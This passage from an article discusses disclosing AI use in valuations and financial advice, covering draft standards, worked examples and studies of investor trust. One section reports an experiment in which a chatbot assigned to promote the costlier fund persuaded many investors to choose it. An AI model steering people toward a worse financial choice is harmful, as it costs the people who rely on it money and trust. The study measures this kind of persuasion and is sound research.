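The Australian draft is stronger than the RICS standard in advising valuers to record which AI tool they used and the date of the output, because the same input may give a different answer later. Valuers who use an LLM should also save the prompt and the full answer. In *Matter of Weber*, the expert could not recall the prompt, and a record of the date alone would not have shown what it was.

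In one of the draft's worked examples, a valuer, David, is valuing a logistics company for a shareholder buy-out, and the shareholders have agreed to accept his figure. Early indications are that the company is worth between $20 million and $30 million. An AI-built discounted cash flow assumes that revenue grows by 11% a year, although growth in the industry has historically been 4% to 5%. A much lower growth rate would cut the value by several million dollars, enough to change which shareholder benefits. David's working papers should show the basis for each main assumption, how much the value depends on it, and his own analysis. A shareholder who loses out could then see why he chose the growth rate.

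In another example, Emma, a valuer, has used AI to review contracts, write parts of her report and check her choice of market multiples, but her engagement letter doesn't mention AI. The draft advises her to agree with the client on what to disclose. Her report should then explain what the AI did, and state that she checked its work and is responsible for the result. Under the RICS standard, a surveyor in her position would already be in breach, because the client should have known about the AI tools before the surveyor used them.

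Experts also have to check the rules of the court that will receive their report. According to the draft, the Supreme Court of New South Wales lets experts use generative AI to summarise documents or prepare a chronology, but they need the court's permission to use it to draft the report.

### Rewriting a finding

Without a record, the memo on the house might say: "Our analysis shows that the property is worth £400,000." The reader can't tell that "our analysis" was a model or how far out it might be. Using the record, the surveyor could write instead:

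"After I corrected the floor area, a valuation model estimated the house at £372,000, with an 80% prediction interval of £327,000 to £428,000. I have inspected the house and compared it with three recent sales, and I value it at £370,000."

The interval uses the model's past errors from the earlier house example, −12% and +15%, so it describes only the model's accuracy. To put a range around her own figure of £370,000, the surveyor would need a record of how far her valuations have been from sale prices.

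Each reader also needs information specific to their decision. The committee needs to know that the loan is 75.7% of the surveyor's value, just over the limit, whereas it was 70% of the model's original figure. The borrower needs to know which fact they could dispute, such as "we excluded the loft room because we found no building-regulations approval for it", so that they can send in the certificate if they have it.

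### Investors and forecasts that mention AI

Firms may be reluctant to mention AI because doing so can make readers trust a figure less. Stradi and Verdickt tested this in *Man vs. Machine* (2024), using four experiments with 3,600 Americans who had investment experience. In the main experiment, 1,800 people estimated the S&P 500's return over the next year, read a forecast of 5%, and then estimated the return again. Everyone read the same forecast and reasoning, randomly attributed to Goldman Sachs analysts, to Goldman Sachs analysts using advanced AI tools, or to an AI model alone.

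Investors typically moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the forecast, so someone who expected 8% would finish at about 6.5%. They moved significantly less when the analysts had used AI. They also found the human analysts most credible and the AI model least credible, though the differences were small, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in follow-up tests.

Technical detail can affect trust without helping readers judge accuracy. In another of the experiments, 600 people read an AI model's forecast, which sometimes named the model's statistical method. They moved further towards the forecast when it named ordinary least squares, a simple form of regression, but not when it named deep learning, which tends to forecast better. A disclosure should therefore give the tool's past error on similar cases, which is more informative than the name of its method.

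### Customers and advice from a banker

Involving a person in giving AI advice can make others more likely to follow it. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks in 2021 and trained a neural network to predict which personal loans would default. 27 bankers assessed loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and gave their final advice on whether to invest. Their advice differed from the AI's in 30% of cases but was not significantly more or less accurate.

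The researchers then recruited bank customers and included 130 of them in the analysis. Each had €100 to invest in each of ten loans, with a chance of being paid according to one of their decisions. They made their choices, received advice and chose again. The advice came at random from the AI, from a banker who had used the AI and had the final say, or from a banker whose use of AI the researchers did not mention.

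On the four loans for which the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final choices matched that advice 79.2% of the time when it came from a banker using AI and 68.3% of the time when it came from AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. Customers followed the banker to a similar extent whether or not they knew about the AI.

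In a separate online experiment, the banker's involvement seemed to increase emotional trust, but there was no evidence that it made people expect better advice. Customers who relied more on the advice ended up better off, so the banker's involvement helped them here. But the banker's advice and the AI's were each right on seven of the ten loans. If the advice had been poor, the extra trust would have cost customers money.

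### A chatbot that recommends the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how far people follow bad advice. In April and May 2026, online participants decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

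For someone investing 100 units each time, the first fund leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units before any market gains or losses, and the second leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so the second is better whatever the market does. For investments of less than about 67 units, the first is always better. The right answer is certain in each case, but finding it takes some arithmetic.

Of the investors who received no advice, 64% chose the better fund. The other investors talked to either a chatbot or a human adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser to promote one of the funds. The chatbot used GPT-5 mini, and the human advisers earned a bonus if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

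| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by a bank with a disclosed interest | 90% | 35% |
| Member of the public | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than members of the public in both directions. The professionals were almost as persuasive as the chatbot when promoting the worse fund, but that comparison is less certain because only 200 investors spoke to a professional.

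Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. But the disclosure was vague. Investors learned that the bank could gain from their choice, but not how much or from which fund. A specific warning, such as "the bank earns more if you choose this fund", might work better.

A firm can't count on complaints to reveal bad advice. Investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, not far below the 4.08 they gave it when it promoted the better one. Greubel and colleagues recommend that firms record each recommendation and the alternatives they considered. If a product is worse than an equivalent one in every outcome, the firm should recommend it only after documenting a reason specific to the client.

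### What a signature tells the reader

Clients rely more on advice that carries a professional's name, so a firm that wants its advice followed has a reason to display the name and play down the AI. The extra trust is deserved if the professional did the work, but not if they clicked "confirm" after six seconds, because that doesn't make the advice more reliable.

If 1,000 customers received wrong advice and the German experiment's gap between 79% and 68% applied to them, roughly 110 more would act on it because of a banker who had checked nothing. Those customers would have been safer if the advice had been labelled as coming from a model. A signature after a nominal review is therefore misleading even if every figure in the document matches the model's output.

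The wording should match what the person did:

| What the surveyor did | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "A valuation model produced this estimate. No surveyor reviewed it." |
| Checked other homes in the batch | "A valuation model produced this estimate. A surveyor checked 60 of the 2,000 estimates in this batch, but not this one." |
| Checked the model's data for this house | "A surveyor confirmed the floor area but did not inspect the house or form an opinion of its value." |
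| Inspected the house and reached a conclusion | "Jane Pryce MRICS inspected the house and values it at £370,000." |

A firm could describe all but the first of these as "reviewed by a surveyor", so that phrase should never appear without details. None of the three studies tested wording this specific, and some readers may ignore it, as investors seem to have ignored the bank's interest. Careful wording also doesn't make up for a missing review, though it can stop a firm from claiming one that didn't happen.

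### When the record becomes a formality

Surveyors with a full week of valuations may start filling in these records out of habit, copying last week's concerns or asking an LLM to write new ones. The file will look complete, but a copied record is worse than a blank one, because the next reader will think a named surveyor considered problems that nobody looked at.

Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work for RICS, argue that the reliability decision is not new work, because it applies an existing duty to a new kind of input. They are right about the thinking, but writing the decision down is new work. If each record took ten minutes, a surveyor who completes 20 valuations a week would spend more than three hours a week on them. Sawhney and colleagues also cite research by BSI, the British standards body, which found that organisations adopting standards tend to gain more than they spend. That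 finding is about standards in general, and the RICS standard contains no evidence that written reliability decisions make valuations more accurate.

A firm can reduce the work of record-keeping by having its software fill in the model version, the date and the output. Facts that apply to every job, such as how the model works, can stay in the firm's register. The surveyor then writes only the parts that need judgement, which are also the hardest to copy from another file without a colleague noticing.

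The firm can also test whether the records show that surveyors considered each house. It could remove the addresses from 50 records and ask a colleague to match each one to its house. If most of the records could describe any house, surveyors are probably not thinking about the particular house they are valuing. A stricter test is to plant errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm puts a wrong floor area in 20 files, and its surveyors record the area as "checked" in 18 of them but correct it in only seven. At least 11 records then describe a check that failed or never took place. That firm would do better to have its surveyors review fewer houses properly, and to label the other figures as model estimates that no surveyor has reviewed.
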